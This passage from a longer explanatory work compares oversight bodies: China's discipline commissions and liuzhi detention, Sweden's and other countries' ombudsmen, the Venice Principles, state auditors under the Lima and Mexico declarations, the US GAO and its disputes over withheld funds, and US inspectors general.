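The law forbids violence and requires investigators to record interrogations. They must normally notify the detainee's family within 24 hours, but can delay if notice might obstruct the inquiry. The detainee has no right to a lawyer during *liuzhi*, and no judge approves or reviews the detention. A complaint goes first to the commission holding him, then to the commission above it. Since the evidence from *liuzhi* goes to prosecutors and courts, a confession may settle the case before any defence lawyer has seen the file.

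Yang (2026), in *China's anti-graft authorities reveal extent of year's work*, puts the number of people whom the authorities detained in 2025 at 47,000.

### A million cases a year

The commissions opened more than a million cases in 2025 and punished 983,000 people, up from 889,000 in 2024, according to Cao (2026), in *China's anti-graft efforts deepen in 2025, with 115 senior officials probed*, and the work report that Yang summarises. Cao also reports that 115 officials of provincial or ministerial rank or higher were investigated, 42 more than in 2024.

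The pace continued in 2026, with 800,000 cases in the first nine months, against 789,000 in the same months of 2025, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官方公布1-9月纪检监察机关立案省部级及以上干部73人* (2026). Investigations of the most senior officials fell from 90 to 73, while investigations of officials one rank down rose from 3,704 to 4,203. The first nine months of 2023 had only about 470,000 cases, according to Shine's *54 senior officials probed by discipline watchdog in first 3 quarters*.

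Few of these cases end in court. In the first eleven months of 2025, prosecutors charged just over 26,000 people in cases involving official duties, according to China Daily's *China maintains high-pressure anti-graft drive, sees rising prosecutions in 2025* (2026). Most of the others received party or administrative penalties, which range from a warning to expulsion or dismissal. Many had not taken money. The CCDI's report for 2025 includes 141,000 cases of "formalism and bureaucratism", which covers officials who neglect their duties or only go through the motions.

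The totals are hard to interpret. A rise could mean more corruption, more effort by investigators or a broader definition of misconduct, and no outside auditor checks the numbers. The public sees only part of the work on senior officials. Yang reports cases against 181 officials whom the party's central personnel department manages directly, but China Daily (2026) counted only 65 such officials in the investigations that the authorities announced on their website during the year.

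### Corruption or faction?

Xi Jinping, who has led the party since 2012, calls corruption a "stumbling stone" to national development and says the party must not lose the fight against it, as CNA's *China punishes 69 senior officials, as anti-corruption drive deepens* (2026) reports. Critics suspect that he also uses the campaign to remove rivals. Both could be true, because if many officials take bribes, a leader can remove rivals by choosing which of the guilty to investigate, without framing anyone.

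This makes the question hard to test, because researchers can observe which officials were brought down but not who else was corrupt. Instead, they test whether political connections predict investigations. Jiangnan Zhu and Dong Zhang's *Weapons of the Powerful* (2017) studied changes of leadership in the provinces and found that rivalry between a new leader and his predecessor could raise the number of investigations of senior officials by up to 20 percent. Peter Lorentzen and Xi Lu's *Personal Ties, Meritocracy, and China's Anti-Corruption Campaign* (2018) examined Xi Jinping's own campaign and judged it to be largely a sincere attempt to reduce corruption. It found that ties to other members of the Politburo Standing Committee gave officials no special protection, although ties to Xi seemed to shield some people.

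The two findings are easier to reconcile than the conclusions drawn from them. A campaign can be a real attempt to reduce corruption in general and still spare the leader's friends. Neither study can rule out that Xi's associates were more honest, but an outsider would want evidence of that from an investigator who did not work for Xi.

### Investigating the investigators

Anyone who can detain an official for months can also take a bribe to release him. In January 2022 a court gave Dong Hong, a former deputy leader of one of the central inspection teams, a suspended death sentence for taking more than 460 million yuan in bribes.

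China's commissions also investigate their own staff. *China's disciplinary bodies penalize over 3,700 staff in 2025* (Yang, 2026) reports that they received over 40,200 reports about discipline and supervision officials that year, opened 4,119 cases and punished 3,763 people, including four of provincial or ministerial rank. They referred 234 people for possible prosecution. Under the 2025 amendments, the commissions can also confine one of their own investigators for up to seven days while they look into a serious suspicion.

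These figures are good evidence that working for a commission does not protect someone from discipline. They are weaker evidence that commissions restrain how their staff treat suspects, because the same hierarchy decides which complaints about its methods to pursue. It may be less willing to pursue an investigator who mistreats a suspect to get a confession than one who extorts money, because extortion embarrasses the party while a confession may help his superiors close a case.

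### Power over subordinates and power over the leader

A Chinese inspector today is much better equipped to act against a provincial boss than Paparde was. His superiors outside the province direct his case and choose his chief, and he can detain the suspect. China's record suggests that a central inspectorate can break local protection networks, at least one at a time. The continuing flow of cases suggests that new networks keep forming.

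This supervision does not extend to the top of the party. Party rules from 2019 normally require a commission to get the consent of the leading official of the party committee at its own level before it opens a formal case. At the centre, that official is the General Secretary. The CCDI's leaders do not claim to be independent of him. Tracking People's Daily's *What the CCDI Plenary Tells us about China's Anti-Corruption & Discipline Inspection* translates a communiqué in which they report that they studied the fifth volume of Xi's writings and kept the commissions' work moving in the "correct direction".

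Xi told the CCDI in January 2026 that power belongs in an "institutional cage" (China Daily, *Xi urges advancing Party self-governance with higher standards, more concrete measures*, 2026). In the same speech, he called carrying out the leadership's decisions a fundamental requirement for upholding its authority (China Information News, 2026). Like Stalin in 1934, he wants inspectors partly to check whether officials obey him. In a speech published that October, he complained of directives that officials ignored or misapplied (ABC Color, *China sanciona a 680.000 personas en 9 meses mientras el PCCh debate*, 2026).

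In September 2026 the party announced that it had expelled two of its most senior generals, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, for corruption and other offences. Outsiders cannot tell whether the charges are fair. With both men gone, the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, had two members left, Xi and Zhang Shengmin, who became head of the military's discipline commission in 2017.

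## The ombudsman, from Sweden in 1809 to worldwide use

In China, people must take complaints about the party's inspectors to other inspectors in the same hierarchy. A parliamentary ombudsman is meant to let people complain to someone outside the hierarchy. Parliament chooses the ombudsman, ministers cannot dismiss him or her, and anyone who thinks an official has treated them badly can write in without paying a fee or hiring a lawyer.

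Supporters of this arrangement argue that parliament, which doesn't run the prisons or the tax office, has less reason than a minister to hide what goes wrong there. Complainants also have firsthand knowledge of what happened to them, which no inspector has. An ombudsman, unlike an imperial censor, is supposed to care about the grievance itself.

### Two ombudsmen in one country

Sweden has one watchdog that serves the ruler and another that serves parliament, and the ruler's came first. In 1713 King Charles XII was in Turkey and had been abroad for almost 13 years. According to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*, his administration at home had fallen into disarray, so he created a Supreme Ombudsman ("ombud" is Swedish for a representative). The ombudsman was to make sure that judges and officials obeyed the law, and to prosecute those who did not.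 The office became the Chancellor of Justice in 1719.

Charles had died the year before without an heir. *The Original Recipe* (Axberger 2009), a speech by a serving ombudsman, describes how the Riksdag's four estates then took over the government, including the ombudsman. Later kings regained their power, but a coup removed one of them in 1809. By then the Riksdag was used to having its own ombudsman. The new constitution let the king appoint the Chancellor and the Riksdag elect a separate *Justitieombudsman*, or JO, with much the same job.

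Today the government appoints the Chancellor, who also acts as its lawyer and serves at its pleasure. Despite having little formal protection, the Chancellor seems to have had a good deal of independence in practice. *Leander v. Sweden*, a 1987 European Court of Human Rights judgment about security vetting, notes that no government had ever told the Chancellor what opinion to give on such matters or to stop monitoring the police. Even so, a citizen in dispute with the government might prefer an official whom the government can't dismiss.

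The first JO, Lars Augustin Mannerheim, had helped dethrone the king and had chaired the committee that wrote the constitution. He could not prosecute the new king, who was immune. But every royal decision needed an official's countersignature, and the JO could prosecute an official who countersigned an unconstitutional one. Axberger says the ombudsmen never used this power very vigorously, and they needed it less once the Riksdag controlled the government directly.

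Ministers are now outside the JO's supervision. Only the Riksdag's constitution committee can decide to prosecute a minister, and the JO must then bring the case. Like China's discipline commissions, the JO therefore does not examine the people at the top of government. But Sweden, unlike China, has another body that does, the constitution committee, and opposition parties have seats on it.

### Why the ombudsman stopped prosecuting

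Complaints were a small part of the JO's work in the first hundred years, when only about 8,000 came in. At first a JO could either prosecute an official or drop the case. Prosecution was a heavy punishment for a clerk's minor slip, so ombudsmen began to issue admonitions instead. Axberger explains that an official who admitted the fault could accept public criticism, but if he disputed it, the JO thought it necessary to prosecute because the official had a right to have a court decide.

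The Riksdag recognised this practice in 1915, and in the 1970s it sharply narrowed the criminal liability of officials. In 2025 the ombudsmen brought two prosecutions, one for a breach of confidentiality and one for misconduct in office, according to *Justitieombudsmännens ämbetsberättelse*, the constitution committee's review of the year's work. Axberger said he wouldn't mind going a few steps back towards the original idea.

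One advantage of criticism, though, is that it doesn't require a crime. An ombudsman can fault an agency if a letter goes unanswered for a year because two departments each thought the other had it. The decision is also public. Erik Nymansson, the chief ombudsman, told the committee in March 2026 that the greatest value of the JO's decisions may be in teaching other authorities how to behave.

The Riksdag now elects four ombudsmen, each responsible for a separate area, and none can influence another's cases. The law sets no formal qualifications, but according to the Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Året i korthet* (2026), the Riksdag usually picks people suitable for the country's two highest courts.

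In 2025 the ombudsmen carried out 18 ordinary inspections and another 18 under a UN anti-torture protocol, which covers places such as prisons and closed psychiatric wards. They may also attend judges' private deliberations. A prison that restricts its inmates' mail must still let them write to the ombudsmen.

### A parent loses 200 days of benefit

The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) summarises a typical case, number 418-2024. The Social Insurance Agency had decided that a parent must repay 255 days of parental benefit, and should then have made those days available to use later. It took seven months to do so, although the parent contacted it repeatedly, and it did not mention that the parent could apply on a paper form in the meantime.

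The child turned four during the delay. Swedish law allows at most 96 days of benefit after a child's fourth birthday, so the parent lost just over 200 days.

A complaint like this must be in writing and should normally concern events of the past two years. An ombudsman decides whether it deserves an inquiry and, if so, asks the authority to respond. In 2025 such cases took 306 days on average, down from 500 four years earlier. In this case, the ombudsman severely criticised the agency, especially because nobody there had taken overall responsibility for restoring the days.

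The ombudsman found that the agency was wrong but had no power to order it to return the parent's days. Someone who wants damages from the state can sue, or can take many kinds of claim to the Chancellor of Justice, the government's ombudsman, who can agree to pay. Parliament's ombudsman can only tell people that they were right. Nymansson described this to the committee as a matter of vindication, which is important to people's self-esteem and to trust in society.

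The office registered 15,429 supervisory cases in 2025, almost all of them complaints, and closed 15,187. It sent only 488, about 3 percent, to an authority for a response. According to Nymansson, the ombudsmen often find something to criticise when they investigate, and they issued 20 percent more critical decisions than the year before. They give no individual reasons when they decide not to look into a complaint.

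Many of the other complaints were never suitable for an ombudsman. About 40 percent of those about the general courts came from people who disliked a judgment and should have appealed instead. Still, it is hard to describe an office that investigates 3 percent of its cases as mainly a service to people with grievances.

Axberger took a different view of whom the JO represents. He considered parliament, the general public, the complaining citizen and human rights, and concluded that the JO's "real principal is the constitution". In his view, an ombudsman must also defend officials against unfounded complaints. On this account, complaints are mostly a source of information. The JO uses them to decide which agencies to examine, which benefits the people who deal with those agencies next.

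### How other countries changed the design

Finland adopted the office in 1919, two years after independence, and kept its power to prosecute. Denmark followed in 1955, and its version became the model for other countries.

The Danish parliament chose Stephan Hurwitz, a professor of criminal law, as its first ombudsman. He could criticize officials and make recommendations, but he did not prosecute. His remit excluded the courts, so he avoided the Swedish argument about whether parliament's agent should supervise judges. It included ministers because Danish ministers run their departments directly, while Swedish agencies decide individual cases without a minister's orders. A country could now have an ombudsman without making him a prosecutor or changing its courts. Hurwitz also promoted the idea abroad in English.

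In 1962, New Zealand became the first country outside the Nordic region to adopt the ombudsman. Critics thought an ombudsman would not fit a British-style system, where ministers answer to parliament for whatever their departments do. The law let the ombudsman, Guy Powles, examine officials' decisions and the advice they gave to ministers, but not the ministers' own decisions. If a department ignored his recommendation, he could report to the prime minister and then to parliament.

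New Zealand later gave some recommendations more force. Under its freedom of information law, a public body must comply with an ombudsman's recommendation to release information unless the Cabinet formally and openly overrides it.

The United Kingdom followed in 1967 with a more cautious version. Citizens had to persuade a member of parliament (MP) to pass on their complaints about government departments, rather than complaining to the ombudsman directly. Many MPs saw handling constituents' grievances as their own job and didn't want a competitor, and ministers feared that a country of over 50 million people would swamp a single office. The "MP filter" gave legislators a stake in the ombudsman's work, but it also meant that someone complaining about the government might first have to convince one of its own supporters. The Crown appointed the ombudsman on the prime minister's advice, so the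 executive chose who held the office, although only parliament could start a dismissal.

From the 1970s, countries leaving dictatorship gave the office a broader purpose. Spain and Portugal made their ombudsmen defenders of rights who could ask the constitutional court to strike down a law. Poland created a strong office in the last years of communist rule, and South Africa did the same after apartheid. Both offices later came under heavy political pressure.

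The Swedish Parliamentary Ombudsmen now count ombudsman offices "of various kinds" in about 140 countries. Parliament does not choose the ombudsman in every case. In France, for example, the president chooses the Defender of Rights, though parliamentary committees can block the choice.

Demand for ombudsmen is growing. The Danish Parliamentary Ombudsman received a record of about 7,100 complaints in 2025, up from about 6,000 the year before. Complaints in Sweden rose by about 32 percent, which Nymansson would like to see as a sign of trust, though he admitted that he couldn't really explain it. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, reported a 54 percent rise and attributed it partly to AI tools that suggest the office to people looking for help.

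### The Venice Principles

Some governments have tried to weaken their ombudsmen. In a debate reported by Aravot (2019), members of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe complained of hostile laws, late appointments, budget restrictions, unjustified audits, obstacles to getting information and verbal attacks by politicians. The Assembly endorsed 25 standards that the Council's legal advisers, the Venice Commission, had adopted that March.

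The Venice Commission's *Principles on the Protection and Promotion of the Ombudsman Institution* (2019) set out how a state should treat the office. Parliament should preferably elect the ombudsman by a qualified majority, after a public call for candidates, which makes it harder for a governing party to appoint an ally. The term should be longer than parliament's. The Commission prefers a single term of at least seven years, since an ombudsman seeking re-election has a reason to please the people who vote on it.

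Parliament should be able to remove an ombudsman only for incapacity or misconduct, narrowly interpreted, and by a majority at least as large as the one required to elect them. The state should fund the office adequately and ask it for a draft budget. It should not cut the office's budget during the year unless it is also cutting the budgets of other state institutions. Auditors may check that the office spent its money lawfully but should not question its priorities. Ombudsmen and their senior staff should have immunity from legal action over what they say and do in their official work, including after they leave.

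Sweden's rules fall short of this, because they allow re-election, and they allow dismissal for a mere loss of confidence. The office has lasted more than two centuries anyway, presumably because Swedish politicians would think it disgraceful to dismiss an ombudsman over an inconvenient finding. Other countries could copy the Swedish statute much more easily than that attitude, which is a good reason for an international standard to be stricter than Sweden's rules. But the principles aren't binding, and a governing party with a large enough majority could follow the rules on election and still choose a loyalist.

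### Is a recommendation enough?

Officials who disagree with an ombudsman can usually ignore the recommendation, so critics conclude that the office is weak. Nymansson firmly believes that Swedish authorities try to follow the JO's decisions. His colleague Katarina Påhlsson told the committee that the prison service had updated its handbooks after her inspections, and that the National Archives had taken steps to release documents faster. A government bill on legal guardians also drew on several JO decisions. These examples show that criticism can work, but the ombudsmen chose them, so they don't show how often it does.

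Other Swedish cases went less well. Inspectors from the JO's office found fault with the routines at a migration detention centre in January 2023 and again in February 2024. Staff there later forgot a detainee in a visiting room for about 14 hours, including the night. A follow-up inspection of the Health and Social Care Inspectorate in 2025 found several improvements, but the agency was still handling a significant share of requests for documents too slowly.

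Even if the JO could give orders, authorities might not obey them. A municipal committee in Sigtuna refused a disabled person's application for personal assistance, lost in the administrative court, and refused again. It kept refusing, despite the court's binding rulings, until the court had sent the case back three times and finally decided the matter itself. The applicant waited more than four years.

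The European Ombudsman has better data, because it has long counted how often EU institutions accept its proposals. In most years of the 2010s, they accepted around 80 percent. That is a high rate for non-binding advice, but it may overstate the office's influence, since an ombudsman who wants a good record can avoid making proposals that an institution is sure to refuse.

British experience suggests that the cost of compensation decides whether the government pays in some of the hardest cases, but not all. In March 2024 the ombudsman proposed payments of £1,000 to £2,950 each for women born in the 1950s, because the government had been too slow to tell them their pension age was rising. The total could have reached £10.5 billion. That December the government accepted there had been maladministration and apologised, but refused to pay. In 1989, by contrast, ministers disputed the ombudsman's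 findings about Barlow Clowes, a collapsed investment firm, but still paid its investors about £150 million.

British courts have made it somewhat harder for ministers to dismiss an ombudsman's findings. In a 2008 case about failed company pension schemes, the Court of Appeal held that a minister may reject a finding of maladministration, but must have a good reason and cannot simply prefer his own view.

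Some authorities are willing to comply but unable to. Nymansson declined to criticise the judges of Hälsingland District Court for long delays, because the court had only two of the seven permanent judges it should have had and had advertised eight times in three years without finding a qualified applicant. Mannerheim had already noted slow handling of cases at the Göta Court of Appeal in the JO's first annual report, for 1810, and it is still one of the most common complaints Swedes bring to his successors.

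## State auditors and the Lima Declaration

People who write to an ombudsman usually know that an agency has treated them badly. But nobody is notified when a department overpays for a building, so governments also employ auditors to check the accounts. In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Department of Homeland Security had paid up to five times the value of a warehouse near Detroit. According to a senator quoted in FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*, the department wanted to turn the warehouse into a detention centre, but it proved completely unsuitable and the department will now have to sell it at a loss.

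### Why auditors want constitutional protection

Suppose an official buys a warehouse and can dismiss the auditor who reviews the purchase. If the auditor reports that the price was fair, readers can't tell whether he checked it or was protecting his job. They would have the same doubt about an honest auditor, so even an honest government could not use the audit to reassure voters or lenders.

An auditor who lacks independence can still catch a clerk who steals, much as imperial censors caught magistrates, but is much less useful against the people who control him. The IMF's *Independent supreme audit institutions promoting fiscal transparency* (2023) probably goes too far in arguing that such auditors cannot use their powers effectively and that their work therefore cannot generate public value.

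A government that cannot dismiss its auditor can still cut the auditor's budget, withhold invoices or block publication. Supporters of independent audit therefore want the law to guarantee auditors' tenure, funding, access to records and right to publish. They want the main guarantees in the constitution, because a government with a parliamentary majority can repeal an ordinary statute. However, mistakes in a constitution are hard to correct, as Taiwan has found with the Control Yuan.

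### Types of audit and types of auditor

A financial audit checks whether the accounts are accurate. A compliance audit checks whether officials followed the law and the spending rules. A performance audit examines whether they spent the money economically and achieved what they meant to. The Detroit warehouse could have passed the first two if the department had recorded the price correctly and followed the purchasing rules. Performance audits are the most likely to embarrass a minister, because they can uncover a scandal even when nobody has broken the law.

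States organise their auditors in three main ways. In Britain and many of its former colonies, an auditor general heads the audit office and reports to parliament, where a committee questions officials about the findings. France has a court of audit, whose members are judges and can penalise officials for serious financial breaches. Japan has an audit board of three commissioners, who decide together.

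An auditor general can act quickly, but a government that wants to silence the office has only one person to replace or intimidate. A board is harder to take over all at once, although parties can divide the seats among themselves. The judges in a court of audit have strong protection and can punish someone without parliament's help, but a court is better suited to dealing with unlawful payments than foolish ones. An auditor general can pursue foolish payments more easily, but may achieve little if the governing party controls the committee that reads the reports.

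### What the auditors asked for

The International Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (INTOSAI), the auditors' own association, adopted a declaration at its congress in Lima, Peru, in October 1977. Auditors like to call it their Magna Carta. INTOSAI's *The Lima Declaration* (2019) states that a country's constitution should establish the audit office, guarantee the independence of its decision-makers and set out how they can be removed. It adds that a supreme court should protect the office against interference.

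Under the Lima Declaration, the auditor should have access to all records relating to financial management and should publish an annual report to parliament. If the office needs more money, it should be able to apply directly to the body that decides the national budget, and it should be free to spend its funds as it sees fit. The declaration also covers all public financial operations, whether or not they appear in the budget. Otherwise a government could keep embarrassing spending from being audited by moving it into a fund outside the budget.

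The Lima Declaration states that an audit institution cannot be completely independent, because it is part of the state. It also states that the government remains responsible for its own decisions and cannot use the auditor's findings to excuse them.

Thirty years later, the association's congress in Mexico City adopted eight more detailed principles, which INTOSAI's *Declarations of Lima and Mexico* (2013) reproduces. In plain terms, they are:

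1. The law should spell out the auditor's independence, and the state should apply that law in practice.
2. The head of the office should have a long, fixed term, legal immunity for official work, and a process of appointment and removal that is independent of the executive.
3. The mandate should be broad, and neither the executive nor the legislature should direct the choice or conduct of audits.
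4. Auditors should have unrestricted access to the information they need.
5. They should have both the right and the duty to report on their work.
6. They should decide what their reports contain and when to issue them, and be free to publish them.
7. There should be an effective way to follow up their recommendations.
8. They should have enough money and staff, which the executive should not control.

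Under the third principle, auditors should examine how officials carry out a policy, but not the policy itself unless the law specifically requires it. An auditor could therefore criticise the price of the warehouse but not the decision to detain more migrants. The declaration also acknowledges that no audit office met all its detailed provisions.

### Does any of this bind a government?

The declarations do not bind any government. INTOSAI's members are audit offices, and they cannot create obligations for the states they audit.

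The UN General Assembly endorsed the general idea in December 2011. Its resolution recognises that auditors can do their job only if they are independent of the bodies they audit. But it merely "encourages" states to apply the two declarations, and only in a way that suits their national institutions, so a government that dislikes a particular principle can say that it doesn't fit. A second resolution, in December 2014, was largely a reaffirmation of the first, according to IDI's *UN Resolution 69/228*. (IDI is the INTOSAI Development Initiative, which supports audit offices, mainly in developing countries.)

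General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, although *United Nations and Commonwealth Heads of Government Resolutions*, from PASAI, the Pacific association of audit offices, describes UN resolutions as binding on all member states. Governments have no legal duty to follow the recommendations, so an auditor who wants to take the government to court needs a guarantee in national law. The resolutions are more useful in an argument, because the auditor can point out that the UN's members have already accepted the principle.

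### Measuring independence

IDI's *What is SAI independence* treats the eight Mexico principles as the benchmark for comparing audit offices. In 2021 the World Bank built an index from similar criteria, scoring audit offices in 118 countries on ten features worth up to one point each. These included how the head is appointed, control over money and staff, and access to records. Only Seychelles and South Africa received full marks.

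An index like this is useful for showing which guarantees are missing, but because it mostly scores legal rules, it is less useful for predicting what will happen when an auditor finds something the president wants to hide.

IDI's regular stocktaking reports come closer to describing practice because IDI asks audit offices about their experience, such as whether the executive interferes with their budgets. But an auditor who owes his job to the president may not want to tell IDI that the president interferes, so the least independent offices may be the least likely to report a problem.

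IDI also runs a rapid advocacy mechanism, known as SIRAM, for auditors under threat. When someone reports a threat, IDI staff gather information, assess the case against the Mexico principles, decide how to respond and follow up. They may issue a public statement or approach the government and its foreign donors. Auditors in Ghana, Sierra Leone and Cyprus have lost their posts despite constitutional protection, and IDI has no power to reinstate anyone. Its influence probably depends on how much the government cares about its reputation or needs the donors' money.

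### The American auditor

GAO has a budget of more than $900 million and nearly 3,000 employees, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. Congress created the agency through the Budget and Accounting Act of 1921, which moved auditing of federal accounts out of the Treasury.

GAO's head, the Comptroller General, has strong protection once in office, since the president cannot dismiss him. CREW's *The changing of GAO’s guard*, by a former GAO lawyer who now works for that advocacy group, points out that a 15-year term must span several presidencies, so a Comptroller General does not depend on the goodwill of any one president. GAO's position outside the executive branch also helps protect it. In 2025 the White House tried to place a team from its Department of Government Efficiency inside GAO, as it had in many agencies. GAO replied that it worked for Congress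 and was not subject to executive orders, according to Colorado Politics' *Senate and Trump on a collision course* (2025).

GAO still falls well short of the Mexico Declaration's standards. Congressional committees choose much of its work, it is established by statute rather than by the Constitution, and the president, whose departments it audits, nominates its head. Until 1980 the president could choose a nominee without formal advice from Congress. A law passed that year created a commission of congressional leaders to recommend candidates. The R Street Institute's *It's Time to Reform the Appointment Process* argues that this reform was incomplete because it still lets the president pick his own overseer.

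### *Bowsher v. Synar*

In 1985 Congress passed a deficit-reduction law that gave the Comptroller General much more power. If the deficit was too large, he would work out how much to cut from federal programmes, and the president would have to make those cuts. The Supreme Court struck down this arrangement the next year in *Bowsher v. Synar*.

The majority reasoned that deciding on the cuts meant executing the law, which is the executive's job. Congress controlled the Comptroller General because it could remove him, and it was not allowed to keep control of an official who executed the law. The power to remove him was enough, even though nobody in Congress had threatened to use it against Charles Bowsher, who held the post. The permitted grounds for removal, such as "inefficiency" and "neglect of duty", were vague enough to cover many disagreements with Congress.

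Justice Byron White, dissenting, thought the danger unrealistic. Apart from impeachment, Congress could remove the Comptroller General only by a joint resolution, which requires the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto, and it had never removed one. White was surely right that Bowsher had little to fear, but the majority cared about who had the power to remove him, however rarely they might use it. The ruling left the Comptroller General's tenure alone but meant that Congress could not give spending decisions to an auditor who works for the legislature. Such an auditor can still declare those decisions unlawful.

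### The fight over withheld money

The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 made that limit important. It restricts the president's power to withhold money Congress has approved, and it requires GAO to report violations. In 2019, President Trump withheld military aid to Ukraine, which led to his first impeachment. GAO found that withholding the aid had violated the Act.

The Act lets a president ask Congress to cancel some spending and hold the money for 45 days while Congress decides. If Congress doesn't agree, the president must release it. But a lot of federal money expires when the financial year ends on 30 September, so a president who makes the request in late August can hold the money until it expires. This is called a "pocket rescission".

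GAO said in 2018 that this would be illegal, and said so again when Trump cancelled nearly $5 billion this way in 2025, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief’s pending exit tees up battle for a successor*. In 2026 he cancelled about $810 million the same way. RedState's *Schumer Melts Down After Trump Ignores Democrats, Makes Long-Awaited Move* (2026), an article sympathetic to Trump, reports that GAO again found a violation and that his budget director, Russell Vought, called GAO "hyper partisan". By November 2026 GAO had issued a dozen reports of violations by Vought's office, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), according to FedScoop's *Ueland says he wouldn’t be a White House ‘lackey’*.

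Vought has described such opinions as "non-events with no consequence". He has a point about their immediate effect, because GAO cannot make anyone release the money. But the Act lets the Comptroller General ask a court to order its release. That power became more valuable in autumn 2025, when the Supreme Court suggested that nobody else may be able to sue under the Act, according to *Lawmakers Launch Bipartisan Process to Select New GAO Head* (Morley, 2025).

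GAO had still not sued by mid-November 2026, although members of both parties had urged it to, according to Politico reporting relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Who is Eric Ueland, Trump’s nominee for comptroller general?*. A Comptroller General did file such a suit in 1975, over housing funds, although Roll Call calls one unprecedented. The government released the money before the court ruled. A suit now would be riskier. OMB has long argued that a legislative office has no power to enforce the law, and *Bowsher* would support that argument. GAO might lose the power to sue altogether if it lost, but OMB can go on ignoring its findings if it never sues.

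### Who will succeed Gene Dodaro?

The choice of the next Comptroller General therefore also affects whether anyone will sue. Gene Dodaro's term ended on 29 December 2025. He had designated Orice Williams Brown, GAO's chief operating officer, to act in his place, as the law allows when there is no deputy. The Senate has not confirmed a deputy since the Nixon administration.

Long vacancies are normal at GAO, and each of the last two lasted about two years. In December 2025 Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the committee that handles the appointment, said it would be a mistake to choose somebody who had been "real active in political processes". The commission then did not meet. According to *Lame-duck Congress expedites search for next GAO leader* (Heckman, 2026), members had 24 hours to suggest candidates after the Republicans lost control of Congress in the November 2026 elections.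 The six Republicans on the commission sent three names to the White House.

On 16 November Trump nominated one of them, Eric Ueland, Vought's deputy at OMB. Ueland has decades of experience in Congress and the executive branch, and told senators he was not "a plant, a stooge, a lackey for anybody". He also said he had deliberately not read GAO's reports on withheld money, to avoid prejudging them, according to International Business Times UK's *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say* (2026). But these reports concern his own office, and he could have read them without announcing a verdict.

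The selection process drew as much criticism as the nominee. In 2010 the commission spent a year on its search and interviewed 13 applicants, and the Senate confirmed Dodaro unanimously. Dodaro and his predecessor, David Walker, argue that the law requires the commission to draw up its list jointly. Ueland's supporters reply that it doesn't explicitly require the two parties to agree. James Lankford, a Republican senator who supports him, thought the White House had followed the letter of the law but wasn't sure it had followed the spirit. More than 20 former inspectors general opposed the nomination, and 540 former GAO employees warned that if one party sees GAO's leadership as partisan, it can easily dismiss even the strongest evidence.

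Paul's committee approved Ueland by 8 votes to 7 on 1 December, with every Democrat against. The full Senate had not voted by then. *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, was refusing to let the leadership include Ueland in a group vote on many nominees. Other Republicans had doubts too. The Daily Beast's *Trump’s Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury* reports that Susan Collins called the connection with Vought troubling because only GAO can sue over withheld money.

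Even if confirmed, Ueland might not serve the full 15 years. Talking Points Memo's *GAOing Very Strongly* (2026) reports a budget analyst's point that Democrats could remove him in 2029 if they held the presidency and both houses. They would have to cite a legally permitted ground, and the next Republican government could then remove his successor in the same way.

R Street would prefer Congress to make the appointment itself. It points to a 2023 law that lets a congressional commission choose, by majority vote, the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings. But a majority vote would not have prevented the dispute over Ueland. Six of the ten members of GAO's commission were Republicans, so they could have appointed him without facing Tillis or Collins on the Senate floor.

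Requiring support from both parties would be a better safeguard, though it could cause a long deadlock like Taiwan's. GAO is better able to function during a deadlock than the Control Yuan, whose staff cannot exercise absent members' powers. Brown has all the legal powers of a Comptroller General, including the power to sue, until the Senate confirms someone else.

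## US inspectors general, who report to both agency and Congress

GAO's auditors come from outside a department and have to learn how it works before they can tell what has gone wrong. Congress also wanted auditors who were already there. An inspector general's staff work in the agency all year, so they know which office keeps the invoices and whose figures are unreliable. An employee who would never write to a senator might phone them. They can also warn the agency head about a bad contract while there is still time to cancel it.

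But an agency head who hears about a problem early also has more time to hide it. The United States addresses this through *dual reporting*, in which the inspector general also reports to Congress. This gives the agency head a good reason to fix the problem rather than hide it.

Working inside one agency limits what an IG can examine. In Afghanistan, the Defense Department's IG could examine the American military's efforts to train the Afghan air force, but not other departments' reconstruction work. Congress created a temporary special IG to track reconstruction spending across all the departments involved.

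### Why Congress passed the Inspector General Act

Some agencies had auditors and investigators long before 1978, but they could work for the officials whose programmes they examined. In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in the units that should have caught it. A House committee recommended putting all those units under one official who would report directly to the secretary and run no programmes. Congress gave the department an inspector general in 1976 and the new Department of Energy one in 1977. The Inspector General Act of 1978 extended the model to 12 more agencies.

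The inspector general model reduced auditors' conflicts of interest but didn't end them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Senate committee that handled the bill said the model removed an "inherent conflict of interest", because auditors would no longer work for the person whose programmes they audited. The Agriculture Department's IG doesn't work for the official in charge of school lunches, but still works under the secretary, who has to defend school lunches and the department's other programmes to Congress.

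### What "general supervision" allows

The Act is now part of Title 5 of the U.S. Code. It requires the president to choose IGs without regard to party, solely for their integrity and their ability in fields such as auditing, law or investigations. An IG works under the "general supervision" of only the agency head, or the deputy if the head delegates the job, so an assistant secretary whose programme is under audit cannot give the auditors orders. Even the agency head normally may not stop an IG from starting or finishing an audit or investigation, or from issuing a subpoena.

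The agency head supervises the inspector general (IG) but has little control over the IG's work. The head can ask for a review, dispute a finding or propose a smaller budget than the IG wanted, but the IG decides what to examine and whom to hire. The agency must provide the IG's office space, equipment and telephones, so the two sides need some goodwill to work together day to day.

The law also keeps IGs from running the agency's programmes. An IG who managed the school lunches would have to audit his own work.

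### From a hotline call to a recommendation

Suppose an employee calls the IG's hotline and says that a manager is paying a contractor for training courses that nobody attends. The IG must protect the caller's identity. The IG opens an audit of the training programme and an investigation of the manager, and neither the manager nor the secretary has a say in that decision.

The auditors ask for the invoices and attendance lists. The U.S. Code entitles them to all the department's records on the programme, but they cannot use a subpoena, because IGs may not subpoena federal agencies. If the manager's office refuses to hand over the lists, the IG has to complain to the secretary. The IG has stronger legal tools against outsiders such as the contractor, because it can subpoena their records and ask a court to enforce the subpoena.

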